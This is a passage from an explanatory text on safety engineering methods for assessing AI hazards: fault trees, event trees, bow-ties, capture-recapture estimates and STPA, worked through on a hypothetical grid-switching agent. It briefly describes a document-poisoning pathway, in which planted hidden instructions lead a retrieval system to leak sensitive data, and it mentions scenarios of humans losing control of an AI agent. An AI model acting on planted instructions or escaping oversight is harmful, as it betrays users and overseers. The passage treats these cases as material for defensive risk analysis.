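The instructions had warned everybody that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Slovic and colleagues slightly understate how well the mechanics did by describing them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same short tree. The groups were small, so some of the difference may be chance, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

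In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A hazard log with gaps could likewise make a system look safer than it is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two. An analyst who splits "agent error" into six entries but leaves the crew-location record as one may therefore lead readers to give the agent more weight.

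The reason people overlook the gaps is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability (the missing causes do not come to mind), ambiguity about what the branches cover, and the credibility of the story that came with the tree. Any of these could affect someone reviewing a respected colleague's log. For the same reasons, an analyst who fills in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category for unlisted scenarios by intuition will probably make it too small.

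### Several teams, one plant

Eleven European teams analysed the risks of the same chemical installation around 1990. Their final results differed enormously, and the organisers could not explain the differences in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). A second exercise, from 1998 to 2001, therefore compared the teams' work stage by stage. Seven teams analysed an ammonia storage plant with tanks, pipelines, and terminals for ships and trucks. Each team chose its own method for finding hazards. Some used HAZOP, SWIFT or similar methods, which start from deviations and failures. Others started from a major accident and worked back to its causes, or went through the plant area by area with a checklist.

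Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that seven teams produced scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but all found the most important hazardous events.

This is reassuring, but only about accidents that could do damage outside the site, which were what the seven teams were looking for. At an ammonia store, these are mostly large releases from a tank, a pipe or a loading arm, so the number of possibilities is limited. The teams had also visited the plant together and worked from the same documents. A detailed analysis of human and managerial factors was outside the project's scope, and teams that agreed a tank might burst could still have very different ideas about what would cause it. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote against applying the result to accident prevention, because the methods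 differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures.

The teams also dropped some scenarios after the search, when they shortened their lists. They understood "likely event" and "catastrophic event" differently, so one team could keep a scenario that another would discard. *ASSURANCE* (Hourtolou, 2002), a report by one of the participating institutes, concludes that expert judgement was the most important source of variation in the overall results.

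The Process Improvement Institute, a process-safety consultancy, reports even closer agreement, with two HAZOP teams each missing only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. This figure comes from the firm's own account of its experience. But the firm also says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited do not properly cover modes other than continuous running, such as start-up and shutdown.

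### Methods judged against accidents

Agreement between teams does not reveal hazards that they all missed. Finding those requires an outside standard, usually a set of real accidents.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank. They listed what had contributed to each event, then judged which of these contributors each method would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which concentrates on operators' mistakes) and MORT (which concentrates on management oversight).

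Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors, and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms, without the detail that mattered in a particular incident.

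Suokas and Pyy estimated what these methods would have found, without carrying out the analyses, and they knew how each incident had ended, which makes causes look easier to foresee. Other studies have checked real analyses after an accident. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, say that such studies commonly find that the analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. But teams usually act on the hazards they find, so the hazards that cause accidents are disproportionately ones that people missed. A good HAZOP therefore probably finds more than half of all hazards.

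The consultancy's 5% and this 50% can both be right, because two teams with the same training may list nearly the same hazards and still miss the same half of the actual hazards.

The breakdown by type is more useful for AI risk assessment than the overall figure, because the methods did worst on information and human contributors. In the switching system, the out-of-date crew-location record is an information contributor, and the dispatcher who approves drafts without reading them is a human one.

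### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a long hazard list in minutes, as Hong and colleagues found with their hiking chatbot, but the list can still be incomplete. An evaluation should report recall, meaning how many of the hazards on a trusted reference list the model found. It should also report how many of the model's entries were wrong or useless, and what experts had to add.

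Two early studies tested language models as aids to hazard analysis. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked a model to help with an STPA of a simple water heater, and two experienced analysts rated its answers as useful, not useful or incorrect. Separating "not useful" from "incorrect" matters because a reviewer can spend a whole day on entries that are true but change nothing. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention, but may outperform human experts with careful design. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant, although ChatGPT still tended to be conservative and less comprehensive.

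Models have improved a lot since then, but some of the difficulty remains. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier models on hazard analysis records from the car industry. The models wrote plausible hazard descriptions but were unreliable at classifying the risk under the industry's safety standard. They often left out the context of the driving scenario and misjudged whether a driver could regain control. Asking them to reason step by step helped little, except in estimating how long a system can tolerate a fault before the fault becomes dangerous.

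*SAFARI* covers only one kind of malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. Its reference answers come from engineers' own records, so a high score on it, or on any benchmark of this design, means that a model agrees with the engineers. If the model found a real hazard that all of them had missed, it would get no credit unless an expert recognised it.

For the switching system, a model would probably list "agent misreads an abbreviation" without help. It would be much less likely to list a crew walking to the next stretch in three minutes while the record updates every five, because it would have to be given both numbers. A sensible procedure is for the team to finish its own list, give the model a detailed description of the operation, and then check each hazard the model adds.

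### How far this applies to general-purpose AI

The omitted-branches experiment probably applies fairly directly to lists of AI hazards, because it is about how people read lists. For a narrow system such as the switching agent, the accident studies are also a reasonable guide to which types of hazard a team will overlook, though not to the exact percentages.

For a general-purpose model, the percentages have no clear meaning. An ammonia store has a certain number of tanks and pipes, and engineers know from experience what happens when one breaks. People find new uses for a general-purpose model every week, so nobody knows the total number of hazards from which to calculate a percentage. There are also fewer finished analyses to compare. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards address narrow systems, and that established hazard techniques have so far been applied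 to frontier models only to a limited extent. If two teams assessing such a model agreed closely, the reason could simply be that they had read the same dozen papers.

A developer can still measure completeness for a bounded part of the problem. For example, two teams could each search for the hazards of letting a model read and send a company's email, then compare their lists. The full set of the model's hazards is too broad for this.

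### Checking a finished list

The most direct check is to have other people repeat the search. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a case history from the oil and gas industry, compares completed HAZOPs with a "cold eyes" what-if review. A fresh team should write its own list before it sees the existing one. Otherwise its members will underestimate how much the existing list leaves out, as the mechanics did with the short tree.

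The second search should use a different kind of method from the first. SWIFT and HAZOP both suit the switching system, but both start from deviations, so running one after the other may leave the same gaps. Suokas and Pyy recommend adding detailed analyses of important human activities, which here would include the crew's report of its position and the dispatcher's approval.

Another good complement is to start from a harm and work backwards. Suppose a worker has been electrocuted on stretch B. The conductor must have been live, so the team asks where the electricity could have come from. Somebody may have closed a switch, or never opened it. Or a customer on stretch B may have started a generator during the power cut and fed electricity back into the line, which the interlock cannot prevent. No HAZOP of the switching order would reveal this possibility, because the order was correct and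 everybody followed it.

Slovic and colleagues also list ways in which experts overlook pathways to disaster, and these make good prompts for a second team. Experts can miss a common cause, where one event makes several systems fail. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables of separate safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Experts can also overlook how people respond to a safety measure. Levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but each one does more damage. Similarly, crews who trust the interlock may stop earthing the line.

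An operator can later check the list against incidents if it keeps a dated copy of the log that nobody can edit. After each accident or near miss, the operator looks for the hazard in that copy and records whether the entry was specific, general or absent. "Data quality problems" should not count as a hit for a lost crew update, because the entry is too vague to act on. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents and nobody has died in them.

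### Estimating how many hazards remain

Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards in the switching system and team B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. Team A found two thirds of B's hazards. If B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, A also found about two thirds of the total, *N*:

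$$\frac{40}{N}\approx\frac{20}{30},\qquad N\approx\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60$$

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain to be found. With lists this short, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from 50 to about 70, so anywhere from none to about 20 could remain.

That interval assumes that the teams searched independently and that all hazards were about equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Suppose the system has 100 hazards and both teams use the same taxonomy, which covers only 60 of them. The teams find 40 and 30 of those 60, with 20 in common, and none of the other 40. The estimated total is still 60, which implies that 10 hazards remain to be found, but the actual number is 50.

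Sharing a language model causes a similar error. Suppose there are 60 hazards, and after their own searches both teams copy the same 12 correct entries from a model. On average, team A already had eight of them, team B had six, and four were on both lists. The lists grow to 44 and 36, but the overlap jumps from 20 to 28, so the estimated total falls to 44 × 36 / 28 ≈ 57. The teams have now found 52 hazards, only two more than before, but their estimate of how many remain falls from ten to about five, when eight actually remain.

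The estimate for the consultancy's HAZOP teams would be even more reassuring. If each team had found 100 scenarios, with 95 in common, they would have found 105 between them, and the estimated total would be just over 105. The calculation would give the same result even if both teams had ignored start-up and shutdown.

The estimate can also be too high. Teams with different specialities find fewer hazards in common than chance would predict, and the overlap also looks too small when two teams describe the same hazard differently and nobody notices. False entries raise the estimate too, since the other team is unlikely to have invented the same ones. Using different people and a different method for the second search is the best way to find new hazards, but it also makes the estimate least trustworthy. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, once somebody has checked for duplicates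 and false entries. If the teams shared their sources, a low estimate is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

### When to stop

A HAZOP ends when the team has worked through every node, and a workshop ends when people run out of ideas or time. Both stopping points measure effort, so a better reason to stop is that a fresh team using a different method has added nothing serious. The severity of new hazards matters more than their number. If the last session produced ten minor variations on known hazards, the team can probably stop, but it should hold another session if the last one produced even one new way a line worker could be killed.

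For a general-purpose model, the release date often determines when the search for hazards before release ends, and the search has to continue while people use the model. Stopping is easier to defend if the log also records where nobody looked. Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For the switching system, a page headed "not searched" might list storms, maintenance of the radio network, and customers' generators. A reviewer who would not otherwise have noticed these gaps can then ask why they were left out.

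## Tracing a pathway with event trees and fault trees

A hazard log describes each danger in a line or two, which is rarely enough to show how it would hurt someone or where people could intervene. Safety engineers mostly use two kinds of diagram to fill in the steps. An event tree runs forward from the first thing that goes wrong, and a fault tree runs backward from the harm. Nuclear engineers first combined them on a large scale in the 1970s, and the argument over their results is still a good guide to how far to trust such diagrams.

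### From a log entry to a pathway

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may work or fail, and the final harm. Entry H3 in the switching-order log has only some of these. It records that an order might close a switch while a crew is on the line, perhaps because the agent confuses "isolate" with "restore". Written out in full, the pathway has five parts:

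- Initiating event: the agent drafts an order that would energise an occupied line.
- Preconditions: a crew is at work on the line, the network on the other side of the switch is live, and the control room can operate the switch remotely.
- Intermediate events: the dispatcher approves the order, the interlock lets it through, and the switch closes.
- Barriers: the dispatcher's check, the interlock and the crew's local earth.
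- Harm: the current kills a worker.

The initiating event describes what the order would do but not why the agent drafted it, so one pathway can cover every cause, including an out-of-date crew-location record.

Preconditions are easy to forget because they are already true when the pathway starts. They can also be the easiest place to break it. If the crew locks the switch open by hand for the length of the job, the control room cannot close it, and the later steps can no longer lead to harm.

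### Working forward with an event tree

To draw an event tree, the analyst writes the initiating event on the left, then adds the barriers from left to right in the order in which they would act. At each barrier, the tree splits into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. Every route from left to right is a possible course of events with its own outcome. The probability on each branch is conditional, meaning it applies only if the earlier events on that route have happened.

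Suppose the switching agent drafts 20,000 orders a year and 1 in 10,000 would energise an occupied line. That makes two initiating events a year. Suppose also that the dispatcher misses a bad order with probability 0.1, the interlock fails to block it with probability 0.05, and the crew has no local earth in place with probability 0.2. The tree then has four routes:

| Dispatcher | Interlock | Local earth | Outcome | Times a year |
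|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects (0.9) | Not needed | Not needed | The order never goes out | 1.8 |
| Approves (0.1) | Blocks (0.95) | Not needed | The switch stays open | 0.19 |
| Approves (0.1) | Fails (0.05) | In place (0.8) | The line goes live, but the earth protects the crew | 0.008 |
| Approves (0.1) | Fails (0.05) | Absent (0.2) | Electrocution | 0.002 |

The last row comes from multiplying along the route:

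$$2\times 0.1\times 0.05\times 0.2=0.002\ \text{electrocutions a year}$$

This is an average of one death in 500 years. The estimate is slightly pessimistic in counting a death every time an unearthed line goes live, even if nobody is touching the conductor. The more serious problem is that the multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. They do not when the crew-location record is wrong, so the true death rate is higher.

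The other rows are also useful because the operator can check them without waiting 500 years. The tree predicts that the interlock will block a bad order about once every five years. If it blocks three in the first year, something on the left of the tree is wrong. Perhaps the agent makes more mistakes than expected, or the dispatcher catches fewer.

The same layout works for misuse. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the initiating event is the release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. The branches depend on whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Numbers are harder to find here than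 for an interlock, and analysts often have to ask experts for them.

### Working backward with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause, and stops at events that need no further explanation. Logic gates connect each event to its causes. An event with an AND gate happens only if all its causes happen, while an event with an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

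For the top event "a switching order electrocutes a worker", the tree is a single AND gate with four inputs: a bad order (*A*), a dispatcher who misses it (*D*), an interlock that fails to block it (*I*) and no local earth (*E*). With independent inputs, the analyst multiplies under an AND gate. Under an OR gate, the probabilities add up, minus the overlap:

$$P(X\text{ or }Y)=P(X)+P(Y)-P(X)P(Y)$$

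The interlock's failure probability of 0.05 could come from an OR gate of this kind. Suppose the interlock is off for maintenance 3% of the time and its map of the network is wrong 2% of the time. The probability of at least one of these is 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.0006, or about 0.05. Fault trees usually supply the branch probabilities in an event tree this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains this for reactors, where fault trees provide the chances that safety equipment will work.

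A cut set is any combination of events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event from it would prevent the top event. The switching order has a single minimal cut set, {*A*, *D*, *I*, *E*}. All four things have to go wrong, and fixing any one of them completely would prevent the death. If "it is raining" were added, the set would still be a cut set but would not be minimal.

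Now widen the top event to "a worker is electrocuted on stretch B", whatever the source of the current. One other source is a customer's generator that starts after the crew's voltage test (*G*). The line now goes live if the bad order gets through *or* the generator starts, and the worker dies only if there is also no earth. In Boolean notation, where a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and":

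$$T=E\,(ADI+G)=ADIE+GE$$

There are now two minimal cut sets, {*A*, *D*, *I*, *E*} and {*G*, *E*}. The second is shorter because the dispatcher and the interlock have no control over a customer's generator. A short cut set deserves attention because few events have to coincide to cause the harm, but it is not necessarily more likely than a longer one. If a generator energises an occupied line once in a thousand years, the second cut set contributes 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 deaths a year, a tenth of the first. The missing earth is in both sets, so halving the number of jobs done without an earth would halve the total expected deaths.

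In a fault tree, the gates matter as much as the events. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In words, its branches are: AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI targets the fakes at persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify them. Under the usual rules of logic, amplification alone would destabilise the election, even if there were no fakes to amplify. They presumably mean that the fakes must exist, go undetected, and reach voters through either targeting or amplification. That version has two minimal cut sets of three events each. Better detection would prevent both, whereas in the literal version targeting or amplification alone could still destabilise the election.

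### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram combines both trees around a central event, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the central event, and barriers on the right limit the harm once it has happened.

For the switching system, a good central event is "the line goes live with a crew on it". On the left, the dispatcher and the interlock stand between a bad order and the centre, but the diagram clearly shows no barrier between the customer's generator and the centre. The local earth goes on the right, perhaps followed by a defibrillator in the crew's van. With the numbers above, bad orders reach the centre 0.01 times a year, or once a century.

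Anyone can read a bow-tie diagram in a minute or two, so it is a good way to show dispatchers and line crews what the analysts think protects them. It is worse at showing whether a barrier would still work when needed. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is that humans lose effective control of a powerful AI agent, and the barriers on the right include coordinated international shutdown, a planned incident response and human oversight. But if humans have already lost effective control, their oversight may no longer be a barrier. Two barriers can also look separate on the diagram when both depend on the same record.

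### Choosing a direction, and checking with the other

An event tree is the better starting point when the first event is definite and the barriers act in a known order, as with H3. It also suits a change to a system, such as giving the agent a new tool, because nobody yet knows which harms could follow. A fault tree is the better starting point when one outcome, such as electrocution, is intolerable and could happen in many ways.

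Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions, which they call forward chaining and backward chaining. One of their backward examples starts from the mass manipulation of a society. This harm requires advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. They use backward chaining partly to judge whether the forward analysis is complete.

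In this check, each minimal cut set should match a harmful route through some event tree. In the switching system, the cut set {*G*, *E*} matches none, so the log needs a new entry for customers' generators. The event tree also shows a different harm in its third row, where the switch closes onto an earthed line. The crew is safe, but the short circuit could trip the protective equipment and cut off nearby customers, including people on medical equipment. A fault tree for electrocution leaves out this harm because nobody is electrocuted.

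The two trees should also give the same result. Both give 0.002 deaths a year for a bad order, and a difference would mean that the analyst had drawn one of them wrongly. But agreement is only limited evidence that the estimate is correct, because both trees use the same four numbers and the same assumption of independence. If that assumption is false, both will be wrong by the same amount.

### The Reactor Safety Study

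The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. No commercial plant had ever had a meltdown, so the agency couldn't estimate the probability from past cases. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Thomas Wellock, recounts how officials turned to fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed by 1971. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff directed the three-year, $3 million project that produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

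The executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data could support. Critics attacked it so fiercely that in 1977 the new regulator asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its estimates, because data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had no good way to quantify common-cause failures.

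They could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. The weak treatment of common causes made accidents look too rare, but other choices made them look too common, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done in the Browns Ferry fire. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

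*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. But Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's own reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.

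Lewis and colleagues also wrote that nobody can draw a mathematically complete set of trees, so analysts should show with reasonable assurance that the omitted parts contribute little. They were not persuaded that the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that people start. They also found the study "inscrutable" because its calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

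The Commission accepted the criticism in early 1979 and disowned the executive summary. Two months later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania destroyed one of its reactors. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect those findings. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method gradually returned to favour.

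The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the study prophetic. That is a fair description of the study's account of how accidents happen, but a single accident is poor evidence about whether its probabilities were right. The trees had pointed to small leaks and operator error, and would have done so even if every number had been off by a factor of ten. This fits one of the review's recommendations for cases where data are poor, as they are in most AI assessments today. Analysts should still use the trees to work out how accident sequences fit together, and should state the limits of their knowledge without being pressed for more than rough bounds.

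### How finely to split the steps

Any step in a pathway can be split further. "The dispatcher misses it" could become "does not open the map", "opens the map but does not see the crew" and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues favour splitting because people find it easier to estimate one small step than a whole scenario. Their simplest version for misuse has three steps:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

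The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Forgetting this can lead to large errors. If an analyst divides a pathway into ten steps and gives each a cautious-sounding 0.8, the product is about 11%. If a colleague divides the same pathway into twenty steps and also gives each 0.8, the product is about 1%. The colleague should have used higher numbers for the smaller steps, but people who estimate steps one at a time may not adjust enough. Splitting the *causes* of an event can raise the estimate instead, as it did with the car that would not start.

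Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues were sceptical of very detailed models. Each new step needs its own evidence, which for AI is often thin, so extra detail may only create a false sense of accuracy. Each step may also depend on every other. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Most current models avoid this problem by assuming that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

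A split is worth making if it could change what somebody does. Suppose half of all jobs are short, and crews have no earth in place on 35% of the short jobs but only 5% of the long ones. The average is still 0.2, and the total is still 0.002 deaths a year if bad orders are equally common on both kinds of job. But short jobs account for 0.00175 of that total, or seven eighths, so the operator knows where to enforce the rule. Splitting "the switch closes" into the movements of its motor would add another row to the tree without informing any decision. If two barriers might fail for the same reason, however, the analyst should keep splitting until the shared cause is visible.

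### Pathways that reach into society

All the trees above treat the AI agent as a single box, because a neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates an engineer could measure and combine. A capable system may also find ways to fail that nobody drew, and its behaviour can change with every new version. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore describe pathways at the level of what a system can do and what happens around it, with six elements. Their example is a system that answers questions using a store of documents, into which an attacker plants a false one:

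| Element | In the document-poisoning example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect: a capability, area of knowledge or affordance | The system can add outside documents to its own store |
| Hazard next to the source | Somebody could plant a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate steps | The system processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation operator: how the risk spreads or changes | The system retrieves the document during a routine query and takes an action nobody intended |
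| Hazard next to the endpoint | It sends sensitive data to somebody who should not have it |
| Terminal aspect: the area of life where harm occurs | People's privacy and security, through a breach of confidentiality |

Unlike the five-part pathway for H3, this one has no place for barriers. An analyst should add them, since they are the part the operator can change. They might include screening documents before the system stores them and requiring a person to approve any message that sends data outside the organisation.

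The propagation operators are the most distinctive part of the method. A conventional fault tree for the switching system ends with an electrocution, but harm from a widely used AI system can grow or change form as it moves through society. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 ways this can happen, in seven categories:

- Aggregates: small harms accumulate, or many copies of a system make correlated decisions.
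- Periodic: unlikely events become likely over time, harms appear when other problems coincide, or a system gains new abilities with scale.
- Deviated outputs: the system malfunctions, people misuse it deliberately or carelessly, attackers exploit its weaknesses, or it speeds up automation that nobody planned.
- Alignment modification: the system's goals don't match those of its users or society, somebody gives it harmful goals or removes its guardrails, or an attempt to correct it causes a new mismatch.
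- Distributive: biased outputs or unfair allocation of resources harm some groups, other people's systems automate its use for bad ends, or people become dependent on it.
- Information asymmetry: outsiders cannot see how people use the system, or nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.
- Sociotechnical diffusion: the effects spread into people's minds and bodies, social life, politics, the environment or the economy.

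The assessor applies these to each step of a pathway and asks whether any would increase the harm or create a new route to it. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against a group of patients. The harm adds up over many diagnoses, and other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same patients face the same bias there too. Medical practice comes to rely on these systems, and the small bias becomes a public health problem.

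Some of the operators involve simple arithmetic. An electricity company with an expected 0.002 deaths a year has about a 6% chance of at least one death in 30 years. If a hundred similar companies buy the same agent, the expected total is 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years on average. Those deaths would be spread out over time if the companies' errors were unrelated. But if one model update makes the agent confuse "isolate" with "restore", all hundred companies could get bad orders in the same week.

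Most operators have no such formula. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mainly on structured expert judgement for the steps that pass through society, and to describe the most novel pathways without numbers. The boundaries between their categories are also unclear. They define "accrual" as an unlikely event becoming likely over time, but in the healthcare example they use it for small harms adding up, which is their definition of "accumulation". This matters little when assessors use the list as prompts, but would matter more if two teams tried to compare results by counting operators.

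Feedback is harder to draw in any of these diagrams. Chin distinguishes linear pathways, which suit traditional methods, from non-linear ones, in which minor failures interact or effects feed back into their causes. For example, if crews came to rely on the interlock, the probability of a missing earth might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. An event tree has no branch that leads back to an earlier event, so somebody would have to notice the change and redraw the tree with the new probability.

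## Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

Event trees and fault trees model an accident as a combination of failures, such as a part breaking or a person missing a warning, but some accidents happen without any such failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed.

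System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. It is based on an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In this model, safety is a matter of control. People, software and organisations have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, maps who controls what, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out why each might occur.

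### Losses and system-level hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the switching system, two are enough to start with:

- L1: somebody is killed or injured.
- L2: customers lose power that they need.

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. This is much narrower than the broad sense of the word. "Crew-location record out of date" is a perfectly good entry in a hazard log, but in STPA it is a possible cause of a hazard. The system-level hazards would be:

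- A stretch of line is live while a crew is working on it (L1).
- Customers are without power for longer, or over a wider area, than the work requires (L2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. Naming a component so early makes other causes easy to overlook, whereas "live line with a crew on it" covers a bad order, a customer's generator and causes nobody has thought of yet. They also rule out the word "unsafe", since "the line is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify which state that is. A hazard must also be something the designers can control. Engineers cannot control the wind that may carry radioactive material from a power station towards a city, so the hazard is the release of the material.

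Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint: no stretch may be live while a crew is working on it. A second constraint is that the crew must be protected if a stretch does go live, which is the purpose of the local earth.

### Who controls what

The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. Each controller issues control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is a mental picture of the situation for a person and stored data for software. The diagram shows which commands and feedback can pass between the parts, but people may not obey the commands and the feedback may be wrong.

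For the switching system, the diagram contains this information:

| Controller | Control action | What it needs to know | Source of that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Drafts a switching order | Where the crews are | Crew-location record |
| Dispatcher | Approves or rejects the draft | Where the crews are | Screen that displays the crew-location record |
| Interlock | Blocks orders that would energise an occupied stretch | Where the crews are | Crew-location record |
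| Crew | Tests the line and fits a local earth | Whether the line is dead | Voltage tester |

Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the structure can make a flaw obvious, and here the table's last column shows the common cause. The table does not yet show how the crews' positions could be wrong.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The interlock is a good example because a block on a stretch lasts for some time, so all four apply:

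| Kind | Unsafe control action | System-level hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The interlock does not block stretch B while a crew is working there | Live line with a crew on it |
| Provided | The interlock blocks stretch D when nobody is working there and homes are waiting for power | Customers without power for too long |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The interlock blocks stretch B only after the crew has started work | Live line with a crew on it |
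| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The interlock lifts the block on stretch B before the crew has left | Live line with a crew on it |

The analyst does the same for the other controllers. The agent could draft an order that energises stretch B while a crew is working there, and the dispatcher could approve it.

Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context has to describe the real situation ("while a crew is working there") rather than the controller's information about it ("when the interlock's data show B as empty"). Wrong data are one possible cause of the error, and an analyst who writes that cause into the entry may never look for others.

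An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because an STPA analysis covers the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work. For example, the interlock's failure to block stretch B stays on the list even though the crew might have earthed the line.

### A record that is out of date but not broken

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. For example, the interlock might not block stretch B because a relay inside it failed, its decision rules are wrong, or another controller sent it an unsafe command. The remaining possibility is a wrong process model, meaning the interlock's data show stretch B as empty when it is not.

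Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller's process model may be wrong: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the system has no such feedback.

To follow up "late", an analyst compares how often the record updates, which is every five minutes as specified, with the three minutes crews take to walk from stretch A to stretch B. Suppose both stretches are switched off and another crew has just reported clear of B, so the line is due to go back into service.

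1. At 10:00 the record updates and shows a crew on A. The crew then leaves for a follow-up job on B.
2. At 10:03 the crew reaches B, tests the line, finds it dead and begins to fit the earth.
3. At 10:04 the agent finds no crew on B in the record and drafts an order to restore power. The dispatcher's screen also shows B empty, and the dispatcher approves the order.
4. The interlock checks the record, finds no conflict and lets the order through. The switch closes while a worker is holding the conductor.
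5. At 10:05 the record updates and shows the crew on B.

No component failed in this scenario. The record updated on time, the agent drafted a reasonable order from its data, the dispatcher and the interlock made their required checks, and the crew followed the rules. The fault is in the design, because nobody compared the update interval with the time it takes to walk between stretches. As a result, the agent, the dispatcher and the interlock could all act on the same outdated position.

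*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same general point about AI systems, that a system's state and surroundings can lead to a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

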